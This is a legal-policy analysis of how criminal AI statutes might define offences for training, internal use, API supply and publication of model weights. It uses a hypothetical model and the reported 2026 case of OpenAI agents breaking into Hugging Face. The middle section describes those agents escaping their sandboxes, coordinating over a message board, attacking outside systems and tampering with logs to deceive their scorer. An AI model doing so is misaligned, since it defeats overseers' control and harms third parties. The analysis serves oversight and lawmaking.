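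A charge of attempt is of limited use if the crime is releasing an unsafe model. Attempt generally requires an intention to commit the completed crime, and in November M's developer did not intend to release an unsafe model. By February, managers who believed that M was unsafe and were arranging access for partners might be guilty of attempting to release it. Prosecutors could charge an attempt much earlier if the completed crime were exceeding a compute limit, because a written plan for 1.08 × 10^26 operations and a booking for the chips are good evidence of intention. Legislators would also need to consider the penalty. The U.S. Code punishes an attempt to make an atomic weapon as severely as making one, and Sanders and Casar would also punish attempts.

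### When the crime takes place

A release usually has a date, but M's training lasted 90 days and its abilities grew throughout. If a statute took effect on 1 January, or a manager resigned on 31 December, guilt could depend on which day counted as the date of the offence. That date would be 1 November if the statute punished "beginning" a run, and 23 January if it punished exceeding 10^26 operations. "Completing" training is the worst choice, because developers often keep adjusting a model after the main run, and a company could claim it had never finished.

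The drafter can avoid this by making training a continuing offence, which lasts as long as the run goes on without the precautions. The statute should also say whether 90 days of training is one crime or 90. For M, the designs give these dates:

| Design | When M's developer could first commit the offence |
|---|---|
| Training without precautions | 1 November, if any required precaution was missing |
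| Training above 10^25 operations | 9 November |
| Continuing after a warning | Early January, once managers knew the December result and carried on |
| Training above 10^26 operations | 23 January |
| Possessing a dangerous model | February, after any period allowed for reporting and securing it |
| Attempting to release an unsafe model | February, if managers believed M was unsafe and were preparing its release |
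| Releasing an unsafe model | Not before 1 March |

In the table, only the finished model's result counts as dangerous enough for the possession offence. If two successes in ten also counted, that offence could begin in January. A developer that took every precaution, paused after the December tests and reported the February result would avoid every offence before March except the two compute bans.

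## Covering a developer's internal use of its own model

M's developer began using M for its own work on 1 March, a month before any outsider had access. A drafter could leave that month out of the offence, since every user is an employee and the company controls the computers. A drafter could also include it, because developers often give a model more freedom inside the company than they would outside.

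*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a developer's internal use of a model differs from its customers' use. Customers usually reach a model through an interface with filters, logs and narrow permissions. The developer's staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A model inside the company may also be able to read private code, start training runs and direct other models.

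The companies' own figures suggest that such use is now routine. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code, but in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code in May at just over 80 percent. The two figures probably measure different things.

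Internal use can last months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites an early 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

### Existing rules on internal use

Stix and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes internal deployment as a potential loophole in laws meant to limit large-scale risks from AI. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had little information about how companies use their models internally.

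Kwon and Casper cite the U.S. Senate bill that would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy as a clear example of a law that misses internal use. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment doesn't cover a model that stays in that custody. A company could run a powerful model internally for years, ignore its duty to take part in the programme, and probably escape notice unless an employee reported it.

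SB 53's definition of "deploy" also leaves out internal use, but the Act regulates that use separately. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed internal risk assessments from public disclosure in response to the bill's opponents.

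A drafter should be careful about borrowing SB 53's wording. The Act requires the framework to cover how the developer reviews a model's risks before deciding to "use it extensively internally", but doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to the length of use, its volume or how far the company relies on the results. The ambiguity matters little in a duty to publish a framework. In a criminal trial, though, M's developer could argue that its use was not yet extensive on 1 March, and nobody could say exactly when it became extensive.

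Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use is less settled and depends partly on recital 97. A recital is an explanatory passage that can help a court interpret the Act but can't override its articles. Under recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this passage covers most internal deployment, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work, and adding them makes it part of a system. The European Commission's guidelines support this reading to some extent, since their examples of placing a model on the market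 include using it for internal processes.

But the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It also exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is too narrow to cover a model that helps build the company's next product, but he regards the overall question as open.

The condition about essential processes would be hard to use in defining a crime. If M writes the software behind the developer's paid service, its work is arguably essential to that service. If M only summarises staff meetings, it probably isn't. Yet M could have the same network credentials in both jobs, and those credentials matter more to the risk of a cyberattack than whether the work is essential.

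### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

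OpenAI meant most of its test agents to work separately, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Instead, they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another on a message board, and some attacked Hugging Face, largely to find answers to the test. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research sent investigators to OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200. OpenAI says that no human directed these actions.

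A ban modelled on SB 1047, which exempts reasonable evaluation, would probably not cover this, because OpenAI's purpose was evaluation throughout, even when the agents pursued something else. A prosecutor could still argue that the evaluation had stopped being "reasonable". By OpenAI's account, an agent gained unintended internet access on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed disallowed access later that month. In early July, after an outage, security staff closed some of the routes and the tests resumed, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

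The decision to resume is hard to call reasonable in hindsight. But OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was, so a jury could have a reasonable doubt about whether they should have stopped the tests.

Deleting the exemption would create a different problem, because it would criminalise some safety testing. M's developer learned how dangerous M was by using it in the February tests. If the offence requires knowledge, the early runs might be lawful because nobody yet knew what M could do. But if the safety team then added a filter and repeated the test to see whether the filter worked, the developer would be knowingly using a dangerous model and therefore committing a crime.

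### Contained tests and failures to contain

One solution is to exempt only contained tests. Pistillo finds a possible template in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which exempts scientific research from some duties if it is done under "controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The official guidance describes these conditions as measures to minimise or control exposure, such as allowing only qualified people to handle the substance. For AI, the equivalents might be isolated computers, a list of authorised staff and a limit on how many agents can run at once. Pistillo doubts that a limit on scale suits AI research, because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous. The limit makes more sense as a safety measure, since staff can supervise ten agents much more closely than 1,200.

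Copying REACH would be a problem because OpenAI had measures in place and they failed. An exemption for any developer with containment procedures might therefore have protected OpenAI, at least until its staff noticed the failure.

Defining containment by outside access would be clearer. The exemption would apply only if the model had no connection, direct or indirect, to any computer outside the test environment. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service was connected to the internet. Under this definition, the tests were uncontained before any agent misbehaved, and a network diagram might be enough to prove it. The rule would need an exception for tests that require the internet, perhaps limited to websites approved in advance. It should also require at least recklessness about the connection, so that engineers are not guilty if the sealed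 environment they built had a flaw nobody knew about.

SB 53 contains a more precise exception. Developers must report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get round their controls, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A criminal statute could likewise exempt only the behaviour that a test is meant to provoke. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke attacks on particular software in a sandbox, so the exemption would cover those attacks but not the one on Hugging Face.

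Alternatively, the statute could leave internal use alone and make it a crime to recklessly allow a dangerous model to gain access to a computer that the developer has no right to use. This crime would need no exemption for testing, because a test in which the model stays in its sandbox would not meet the definition. A developer could also use M for ordinary work, as long as it kept M under control.

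OpenAI's own findings show what the evidence might look like. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. A prosecutor could use that finding to argue that OpenAI didn't use a suitable precaution it already had, which would help show that the risk was unjustifiable.

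Recklessness also requires that somebody was aware of the risk, and in a large company such as OpenAI, the staff who know about it may not be the ones who decide whether testing continues. The statute could address this by requiring staff to report any escape by a model to a named officer, and by making it a crime for that officer to let the tests continue before the company has fixed the cause. It would also have to require monitoring, or a developer could avoid the offence by not checking for escapes.

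The main weakness of a failure-to-contain offence is that a developer could run M for months with poor safeguards and commit no crime until M reached somebody else's computer. A ban on uncontained use would apply earlier, but it would also punish developers whose models never caused any trouble.

### People at the edge of the company

An offence that covers only external release needs a clear line between insiders and outsiders, but published definitions draw that line in different places. Pistillo quotes one from Meta that limits internal deployment to the company's own personnel, and another from the researchers Acharya and Delaney that also allows for a few external experts.

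**Contractors.** Many contractors do the same work as employees, on the same computers. If a statute called them third parties, M's developer would be deploying M whenever a contract programmer used it. It would make more sense to treat contractors as insiders when they work only for the developer and under its security rules. A consultancy that takes M away to use for its own clients should count as an outsider.

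**Affiliates.** SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The Act uses the term to add up a developer's revenue, but doesn't specify whether an affiliate is a "third party". A defendant could argue that giving M to a sister company was internal use. The prosecution could reply that a separate company is a third party unless the statute provides otherwise. The drafter should specify whether affiliates are third parties, because a corporate group may include businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

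**Evaluators.** SB 53's exception for outside evaluators encourages testing, and a deployment crime should not discourage it. But an evaluator can lose control of a model as easily as its developer can, so any containment rule should apply to both.

**Employee pilots.** Developers often evaluate a model by letting staff try it in their daily work. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of releasing early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to staff for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with uptake growing over time. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can pass gradually from experiment to routine use without any clear moment of deployment. A statute can create such a moment by providing that use begins when the developer first allows the model to change a working company system or act with an employee's credentials. A pilot on a copy of the company's code would still be a test.

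### How anyone would find out

Customers and independent researchers often notice when a public model misbehaves, but nobody outside the company sees internal use. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who may lack the power to demand information from a company until they can show that the law covers it. The first public sign of the July intrusion came from the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July, three days before a security alert at OpenAI led to an investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network, outsiders might never have heard about them.

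Logs are the obvious evidence, but a capable model may be able to alter them. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to deceive the test's scorer. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondhand summary, adds that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. If that is right, a defence lawyer would have good reason to challenge the rest. The statute should require developers to store logs where the model can't change them.

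Logs of an agent's reasoning are also easy to misread. OpenAI published an extract in which an agent's reasoning described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", but this doesn't prove what any manager knew. Access records are probably more useful, because they show which employee gave the model which permissions, and when.

A voluntary investigation may not produce this evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days on OpenAI's premises for the METR and Redwood inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their remit did not include establishing who knew about the warning signs in May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to determine which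 safeguards were active and what caused the misbehaviour, and thinks this could take weeks or months. Prosecutors with a search warrant would not be limited to the dates a company preferred, but they would first need grounds for the warrant.

Those grounds would often have to come from an employee. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who saw M escape would not qualify. The Assembly committee notes that legislators also removed contractors from the protections. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law, so making unsafe internal use a crime would probably extend protection to that engineer. Contractors would still need their own provision.

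### M on 1 March

Suppose that on 1 March the developer gives 200 engineers access to M and lets M change the company's software using their credentials. M can also reach the internet. The managers have read the February results, and those results are enough for M to count as unsafe under the statute.

| Design of the offence | February tests in a sealed sandbox | Internal use from 1 March | A break-in during a test |
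|---|---|---|---|
| Release to outsiders only | No offence | No offence | No offence |
| Use, with all evaluation exempt | No offence | Offence | Probably no offence |
| Use, with no exemption | Offence once managers know the danger | Offence | Offence if managers know the danger |
| Use, with only sealed tests exempt | No offence | Offence | Offence if managers were reckless about the outside connection |
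| Failure to contain | No offence | No offence unless M reaches somebody else's computer | Offence if managers were reckless |

The developer could not easily describe its work on 1 March as evaluation, because the engineers were shipping the code that M wrote. If it had instead spent March testing M on a sealed copy of that code, it would have committed an offence under only one of these designs, the ban with no exemption.

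## Supplying a model to customers: API access and "placing on the market"

M's developer first gave outsiders access on 1 April and opened a public API on 1 May. The weights stayed on its own computers throughout, which is why it was unclear whether the 2024 Senate bill covered API access. The EU AI Act is clearer, because it takes terms such as "placing on the market" from product safety law and applies them to models that customers use over the internet.

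### Three terms in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of that part of the Act, defines the widest term, "making available on the market", as supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" means making the system or model available for the first time. A developer can therefore place a model on the market only once, however many customers it supplies.

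"Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it first or for the supplier's own use in the Union. The term applies only to systems, which are working products such as a chatbot with its interface. A model is the component inside a system that produces the output, so nobody can put M into service until someone has built it into a system.

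In the Act, "deployer" means a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes. This is usually the customer. An American statute that banned deploying an unsafe model and copied the EU definition would therefore punish M's customers but not its developer.

According to recital 97 of the Act, suppliers may place models on the market through software libraries, APIs, direct downloads or physical copies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add examples such as cloud services, chatbots and mobile apps. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), notes that the final examples consistently mention the Union market, unlike those in the draft. Supply through M's API therefore counts as placing on the market from 1 May, because the API had customers in Germany. The guidelines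 are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A provider that places a model on the market must meet duties such as keeping technical documentation. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, as M was, the provider must normally also assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces these duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. The Act's sanctions on model providers are administrative fines, not prison, so no court has had to apply these definitions to a model provider under the criminal standard of proof.

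### What happens after the first supply

A crime of placing an unsafe model on the market would have a clear date, which account records would prove. For M, the date would be 1 May, or 1 April if any of the 40 partners was in the Union. But M and its safeguards can change after that date.

The first problem is updates. Suppose that in June the developer trains M further, using another 5 × 10^25 operations, and M now succeeds in 9 of 10 simulated attacks. The Commission's 2025 draft would have treated this as a new model. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains that the draft counted a change by the same company as a new model if it used more than a third of the original training compute, which for M is 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The Commission dropped that rule for the original provider in the final guidelines. Clifford Chance (2025) also reads the final guidelines as treating whatever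 the provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's life. The improved M would therefore still be the model that went on the market in May.

Removing a safeguard is even less likely to count as a new supply, because turning off the filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, would not change M's weights. And if outside researchers found a new danger in July, the developer would have done nothing new.

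Publishing the weights is the one step the developer can never reverse, but it would not count as "placing on the market" either. M was already on the Union market by 1 August, so putting the file on a download site would not be a first supply.

A developer could also exploit the rule by first giving M to one European customer, under controls so tight that the supply was not unsafe. That would count as the first supply, so the developer could then open M to everyone without placing it on the market again.

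The EU avoids these problems because the first supply only starts the provider's duties. The provider must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks for as long as the model exists. If a legislature copied "placing on the market" into a criminal ban without those continuing duties, it would copy only the point at which the EU's duties begin.

"Making available" is a better term than "placing on the market", because each new supply of the model can satisfy it. The drafter could also list the later changes that count as a new offence, such as replacing the model with a version that does worse on the required safety tests, or removing a safeguard that the developer relied on in its safety assessment. The list should not include every update, because a developer that risks prosecution each time it changes the model might delay a security fix.

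### Keeping a model available

Covering a newly found danger requires a continuing offence, one that lasts as long as M remains available. American courts are reluctant to treat offences as continuing. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Toussie v. United States* (1970). Robert Toussie had to register for military service between 23 and 28 June 1959 and never did. Prosecutors indicted him in May 1967, almost eight years later, although the limitation period was five years. The government argued that he had kept committing the crime every day.

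The Court disagreed and reversed his conviction. It held that an offence continues only if the statute's explicit language compels that reading, or if the nature of the crime shows that Congress must have intended it. Congress had always treated registration as a single act due on a particular day. A regulation described the duty to register as continuing, but the Court would not let it extend a five-year limit to 13 years. If an AI statute did not say that the offence continues, an agency could not safely fix that omission by regulation either.

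The opinion also gives examples of statutory language that makes an offense continuing. One statute punished a foreign crewman who "willfully remains" in the country after his permit expires, and the Court had held that "remains" can only describe a continuing presence. Under another, concealing a bankrupt's assets shall "be deemed to be a continuing offense". Other crimes continue by their nature, such as conspiracy, which the Court said renews each day the threat that Congress wanted to prevent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statute of Limitations for Continuing Offenses*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors, adds possession of contraband and escape from custody.

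A clause that punished "placing on the market" would almost certainly fail this test. The outcome for "deploy" is harder to predict. A prosecutor could compare M's API to a conspiracy, since every day of service gives someone another chance to use M in an attack. This argument is stronger than the government's case against Toussie, because M's developer runs the servers and answers each request, while Toussie did nothing. But the Court would probably still resolve the ambiguity in the developer's favour. "Make or keep available" would be much safer wording than "deploy", and it would be safer still to add a sentence stating that the offence is a continuing one.

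The choice can decide whether a prosecution is possible. If M's API ran for six years and the evidence emerged only at the end, a five-year limit counted from the first day would already have expired. If the offence were a continuing one, prosecutors would have another five years. The Court explained that limitation periods protect people from having to answer charges after the facts have become obscure. That concern is weaker for M than it was for Toussie, because recent logs would record what the developer was supplying in the sixth year. It still applies to what managers believed when they approved the release.

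A continuing offence would also cover managers who discover in July that M is unsafe and leave the API running. They would need time to react, so the statute should set a period for withdrawing M or restoring its safeguards.

Models already on sale need a transition period, or their developers could become criminals on the day the statute takes effect. Under the EU AI Act, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two years is too long if a model is dangerous enough to justify a prison sentence, but a few weeks for testing would be reasonable.

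### One count or thousands

Prosecutors also need to know how many crimes to charge, a question that lawyers call the unit of prosecution. Suppose they charge the API's first 90 days, from 1 May to 29 July, when M had 3,000 customers. With a maximum of ten years for each offence, as in the 2024 Senate bill, the possible units give very different results:

| Unit | Counts | Combined maximum |
|---|---|---|
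| The release of M | 1 | 10 years |
| Each day of service | 90 | 900 years |
| Each customer | 3,000 | 30,000 years |

No judge would impose 900 years, but the number of counts affects how much pressure a prosecutor can put on a defendant to plead guilty.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. United States* (1955) shows how a court may count offences when a statute doesn't clearly say what counts as one. Bell drove two women across a state line on one trip, in violation of the Mann Act, which banned transporting "any woman or girl" for prostitution. He pleaded guilty to two counts, one for each woman, and the trial judge gave him two consecutive terms of two and a half years. The Supreme Court held that he had committed one offence. Congress could have made transporting each woman a separate crime but had not clearly done so, so the Court applied the principle of lenity and chose the less severe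 reading.

A ban on deploying "an unsafe frontier model" is about as unclear as the Mann Act was about how many offences have been committed. After *Bell*, M's developer would have a strong argument that it committed only one. A prosecutor could reply that Bell made a single trip, whereas M's customers signed up on different days. The developer would answer that it opened the API once and customers then registered automatically.

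Three justices dissented in *Bell* because they thought Congress meant to protect each woman individually. Their reasoning gives little support for charging a separate count for each customer, because a deployment crime protects the people whom M might help someone to attack, and a customer who uses M to write invoices is not a victim. Charging a count for each day would be fairer because the danger lasts as long as the service does, but 90 prison terms for one decision to open an API would be excessive.

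If the statute allowed one prison count per model and fined the company for each day of the offence, the punishment would grow with the length of the offence without multiplying the prison terms. The statute should make publishing the weights a separate count. Otherwise, a developer that had already opened the API could argue that publishing the weights continued the same offence and so added nothing to its maximum sentence.

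### Cloud companies and app developers

More than one company may be involved in supplying M to a user. Suppose a cloud company starts selling access to M on 1 June, under M's own name. In the EU, the developer would still be the provider, which has the main duties. The Commission says the same about a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository.

The cloud company's position is less clear. The Act's distributor category covers only those who supply AI systems, so a company that resells access to a bare model is neither its provider nor, apparently, its distributor. The same gap in a criminal statute would be a problem if M's developer withdrew the model and the cloud company kept running its own copy.

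A drafter could close the gap by covering anyone who controls access to the model. The Commission uses a similar idea for fine-tuning through an API, where control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. For supply, control would mean being able to cut a customer off. M's developer and the cloud company might both be able to do that, in which case both could be liable. But the cloud company may never have seen the February test results. If the developer guaranteed that M had passed the required tests, the cloud company could have the same protection as a food or drug shipper with a signed guaranty. The protection would end once someone notified the cloud company that the guaranty was wrong.

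App developers need more protection. Suppose a firm in Berlin builds a bookkeeping assistant on M's API. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the company offering such an app is the provider of the AI system, while the model provider is the company that places the model itself on the market. American bans without this distinction could apply to the Berlin firm, because its customers reach M through its app. The firm can't inspect M's weights and can cut off only its own users. It should be guilty only if it deliberately defeats M's safeguards, for instance by rewording blocked requests until they pass the filter.

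Some firms also modify the model. In the Commission's view, another company normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A firm could train M on examples of successful cyberattacks using 10^24 operations, which is less than 1 percent of M's original training compute. The Commission chose the threshold to decide who should write documentation, and it accepts that few modifications currently reach that threshold. Criminal liability should depend on whether the change made the model more dangerous, regardless of how much compute it took.

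Contracts between these companies can also shift responsibility. Suppose M's developer gives a Canadian app company access to M under a contract that forbids use in the Union, and the app company launches in Germany anyway. According to the Commission's guidelines, the app company then becomes M's provider if the developer clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union. This is fair if the developer handed over a copy of M and cannot see how it is used. With an API, every request still reaches the developer's servers, so the developer may be able to see that the app has German users. In a criminal case, the contract should count as evidence of what the developer intended, but not as a complete defence.

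### Vetted partners

Limited access can become complicated, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos models. When Anthropic announced the first of them in April 2026, it restricted access to vetted organisations that would use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico, says that Anthropic named 12 US-based technology companies and gave access to another 40 organisations without naming them.

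A developer can supply a model under the EU AI Act without releasing it publicly. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market once the developer makes it available to a single downstream company in the Union. It is harder to establish whether any of Anthropic's early partners for Mythos was in the Union. In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that EU law allowed the Commission to respond to the model's risks whether or not it had access to the model, but he did not say that Anthropic had placed Mythos on the Union market (Report, *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos*, 2026).

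Different organisations also had different versions. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept their access to the preview in June after a U.S. export order shut other versions down. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had Mythos 5 but would not receive Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026). If the Commission's broad view of a "model" applied in a criminal trial, a prosecutor might try to use tests of one version to prove that another was unsafe. The statute should require proof about the version the defendant supplied.

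There is a good case for exempting this kind of access. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* presents Anthropic's restrictions as the kind of precaution that guidance on the AI Act recommends. Restricted access gives defenders time to repair their systems and lets the developer cut off a partner that misuses the model. A ban that treated supplying 52 organisations like supplying the general public would give developers less reason to release a model in stages.

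But a broad exemption would be easy to abuse, because a developer could call every paying customer a vetted partner. SB 53's exception for third parties that mainly develop or evaluate a model is too narrow to cover companies that use the model to repair their own software. A better exemption would require the developer to record each partner's name and defensive purpose before giving access, log the partner's use, and keep the power to end that access. Partners could not pass their access on to others. The 40 partners used M in their ordinary business, so their access would not qualify, and the developer's offence would begin on 1 April.

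## Publishing model weights as the prohibited act

On 1 August M's developer puts the weights on a download site. A prosecutor would find this easier to prove than anything the developer did earlier. The site's records show which account uploaded the file and when, and everyone who downloaded it has a copy that could be used as evidence. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that the file is the one the developer tested in February. Nobody has to decide whether 40 partners are "the public", or whether a team was using M or evaluating it.

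Publication is also the hardest act to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of published copies. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes weights can also no longer monitor use, cut off a user or repair a safeguard after someone finds a weakness. People who hold the weights can also remove protections that are part of the model. AISI found that they can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

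A manager who learns in July that M is dangerous can still close the API, and a continuing offence gives her a reason to do so. After 1 August, taking the file down would end the offence but not the danger. The publisher's liability therefore has to depend mainly on what it knew, or chose to ignore, on the day of release. If the publisher took the file down in the first year, a five-year limitation period would expire before an attack in the seventh, so a drafter may want a longer period for this act.

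### Who counts as the publisher

The policy writer Dean Ball has drafted a statute that offers a useful starting definition. It treats open-weights release as a "distribution mode" in which the developer makes the parameters available for download, and it lists API access and on-device distribution as separate modes. But an app that runs M on a laptop puts the weights on that laptop, and a skilled user may be able to copy them. The offence should cover on-device distribution if the developer knows that users can easily get a working copy.

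Inside the company, the offence should apply to whoever approved the release. An engineer who was told to upload the file may never have seen the February results. If an engineer uploads the weights without permission, she is the publisher, and the company's guilt depends on how well it protected them.

Hosting sites hold far more models than they could test, so it would be unfair to make them guilty as soon as someone uploads an unsafe one. But a total exemption would let a site knowingly keep an unsafe model online. The statute could instead make it an offence to leave the model up for more than, say, 48 hours after an official notice. The same rule would suit mirror sites, which copy other sites' files, often automatically.

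The offence is harder to define for individuals who pass the file on, because some file-sharing programs send pieces of a file to other users while still downloading it. A ban on "distributing" could therefore cover nearly everyone who downloads M that way. The offence should require that the person meant to supply M to others and knew it was unsafe.

### Licensed and staged downloads

Some developers publish weights under a licence that restricts their use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted. A licence limits what a user may lawfully do with the weights, but a criminal can ignore it. The offence should therefore also cover publication under a restrictive licence.

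Restricting who receives the weights matters more. A developer that gives M to three universities, each required to keep it on secure servers, has not published it, but one that approves everyone who enters an email address has. SB 1047's phrase "foreseeably public" would probably separate these cases, but a criminal statute could be more exact by defining publication as supplying weights to anyone except a named recipient who has agreed to keep them secure.

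Developers also release models in stages. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had announced its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. A statute could require a minimum interval between first public access and publication of the weights, to give outsiders time to find dangers while the developer can still act on them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes instead that American companies publish capable models on a regular schedule, but only after independent risk evaluations, and get protection from antitrust law in return.

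### Leaks and theft

If a thief copies a model's weights and posts them online, the thief, not the developer, has published them. The offence should therefore apply to "any person" and not only to developers. To make a careless developer liable too, the statute has to impose a duty to secure the weights.

The California Legislature's SB 1047 included such a duty, requiring reasonable protection even against sophisticated attackers with significant resources. It also required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of an incident, such as a theft or accidental release of weights, that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The proposed FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) classes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

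"Reasonable" security is a difficult standard to apply in a criminal trial. The jury would hear the case after a successful theft, when every weakness looks obvious, and a foreign intelligence service might defeat even good security. A fairer law would list specific measures, such as limiting who can copy the complete weights file and setting an alarm for large transfers, and punish managers who recklessly omit them. If the crime also required a theft, two equally careless companies could be treated differently because only one was unlucky. A sensible compromise would be to impose fines for missing measures and prison only if a leak results.

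Accidents need a separate rule. An engineer who mistakenly makes a storage folder containing the weights public should not be treated as having knowingly published them, but a manager who discovers the mistake and leaves the folder open for three days should be. Hiding a leak from the authorities should also be an offence, because it deprives potential victims of a warning.

### Testing without the safeguards

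M's filter against cyberattack requests runs on the developer's servers and is not part of the published file. Suppose M completes none of ten simulated attacks with the filter on and six with it off. The filtered result matters most for the API and the unfiltered result for publication, so a court could find that M was safe to offer through the API in May but unsafe to publish in August.

Protections inside the model also need testing, but *TamperBench* (2026) warns that developers often evaluate only the original version, which can make safeguards look more durable than they are. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring developers to describe how their tests assessed later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A criminal statute should do the same. Someone with enough money and data could make almost any model dangerous, so the test might consider only changes that cost less than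 1 percent as much as the original training. If the computing power to train M cost $150 million, the limit would be $1.5 million.

This test would reward developers who build more lasting protections. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes safeguards harder to remove.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting weights is misdirected, because customers can also remove safeguards from hosted models that they are allowed to fine-tune. This is a good reason to test those services in the same way, but a weaker reason to leave publication unrestricted. A company that hosts a model can screen customers' training data and close accounts, though its screening may fail, while a company that publishes the weights can do neither.

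### Models made from the published one

Suppose that in September a stranger spends $5,000 removing M's refusals and publishes the result. Under SB 1047, M's developer would have had to consider this risk before releasing M, because the ban covered the danger from derivative models as well as the original. The stranger would have had no duties because, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, someone who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of computing power is not a developer. A criminal statute should cover anyone who knowingly publishes a more dangerous version of an unsafe model, however little the change cost.

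SB 1047's definition of a derivative includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, this leaves out a copy that a stranger fine-tuned for $5,000. The legislature probably meant the dollar figure to describe the upper limit on operations, but a criminal court might resolve the ambiguity in the defendant's favor.

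The summary also confirms that SB 1047's shutdown duty did not require developers to shut down published copies held by other people. This is fair, since developers couldn't do so, but it means a shutdown rule does not reduce the danger of publication.

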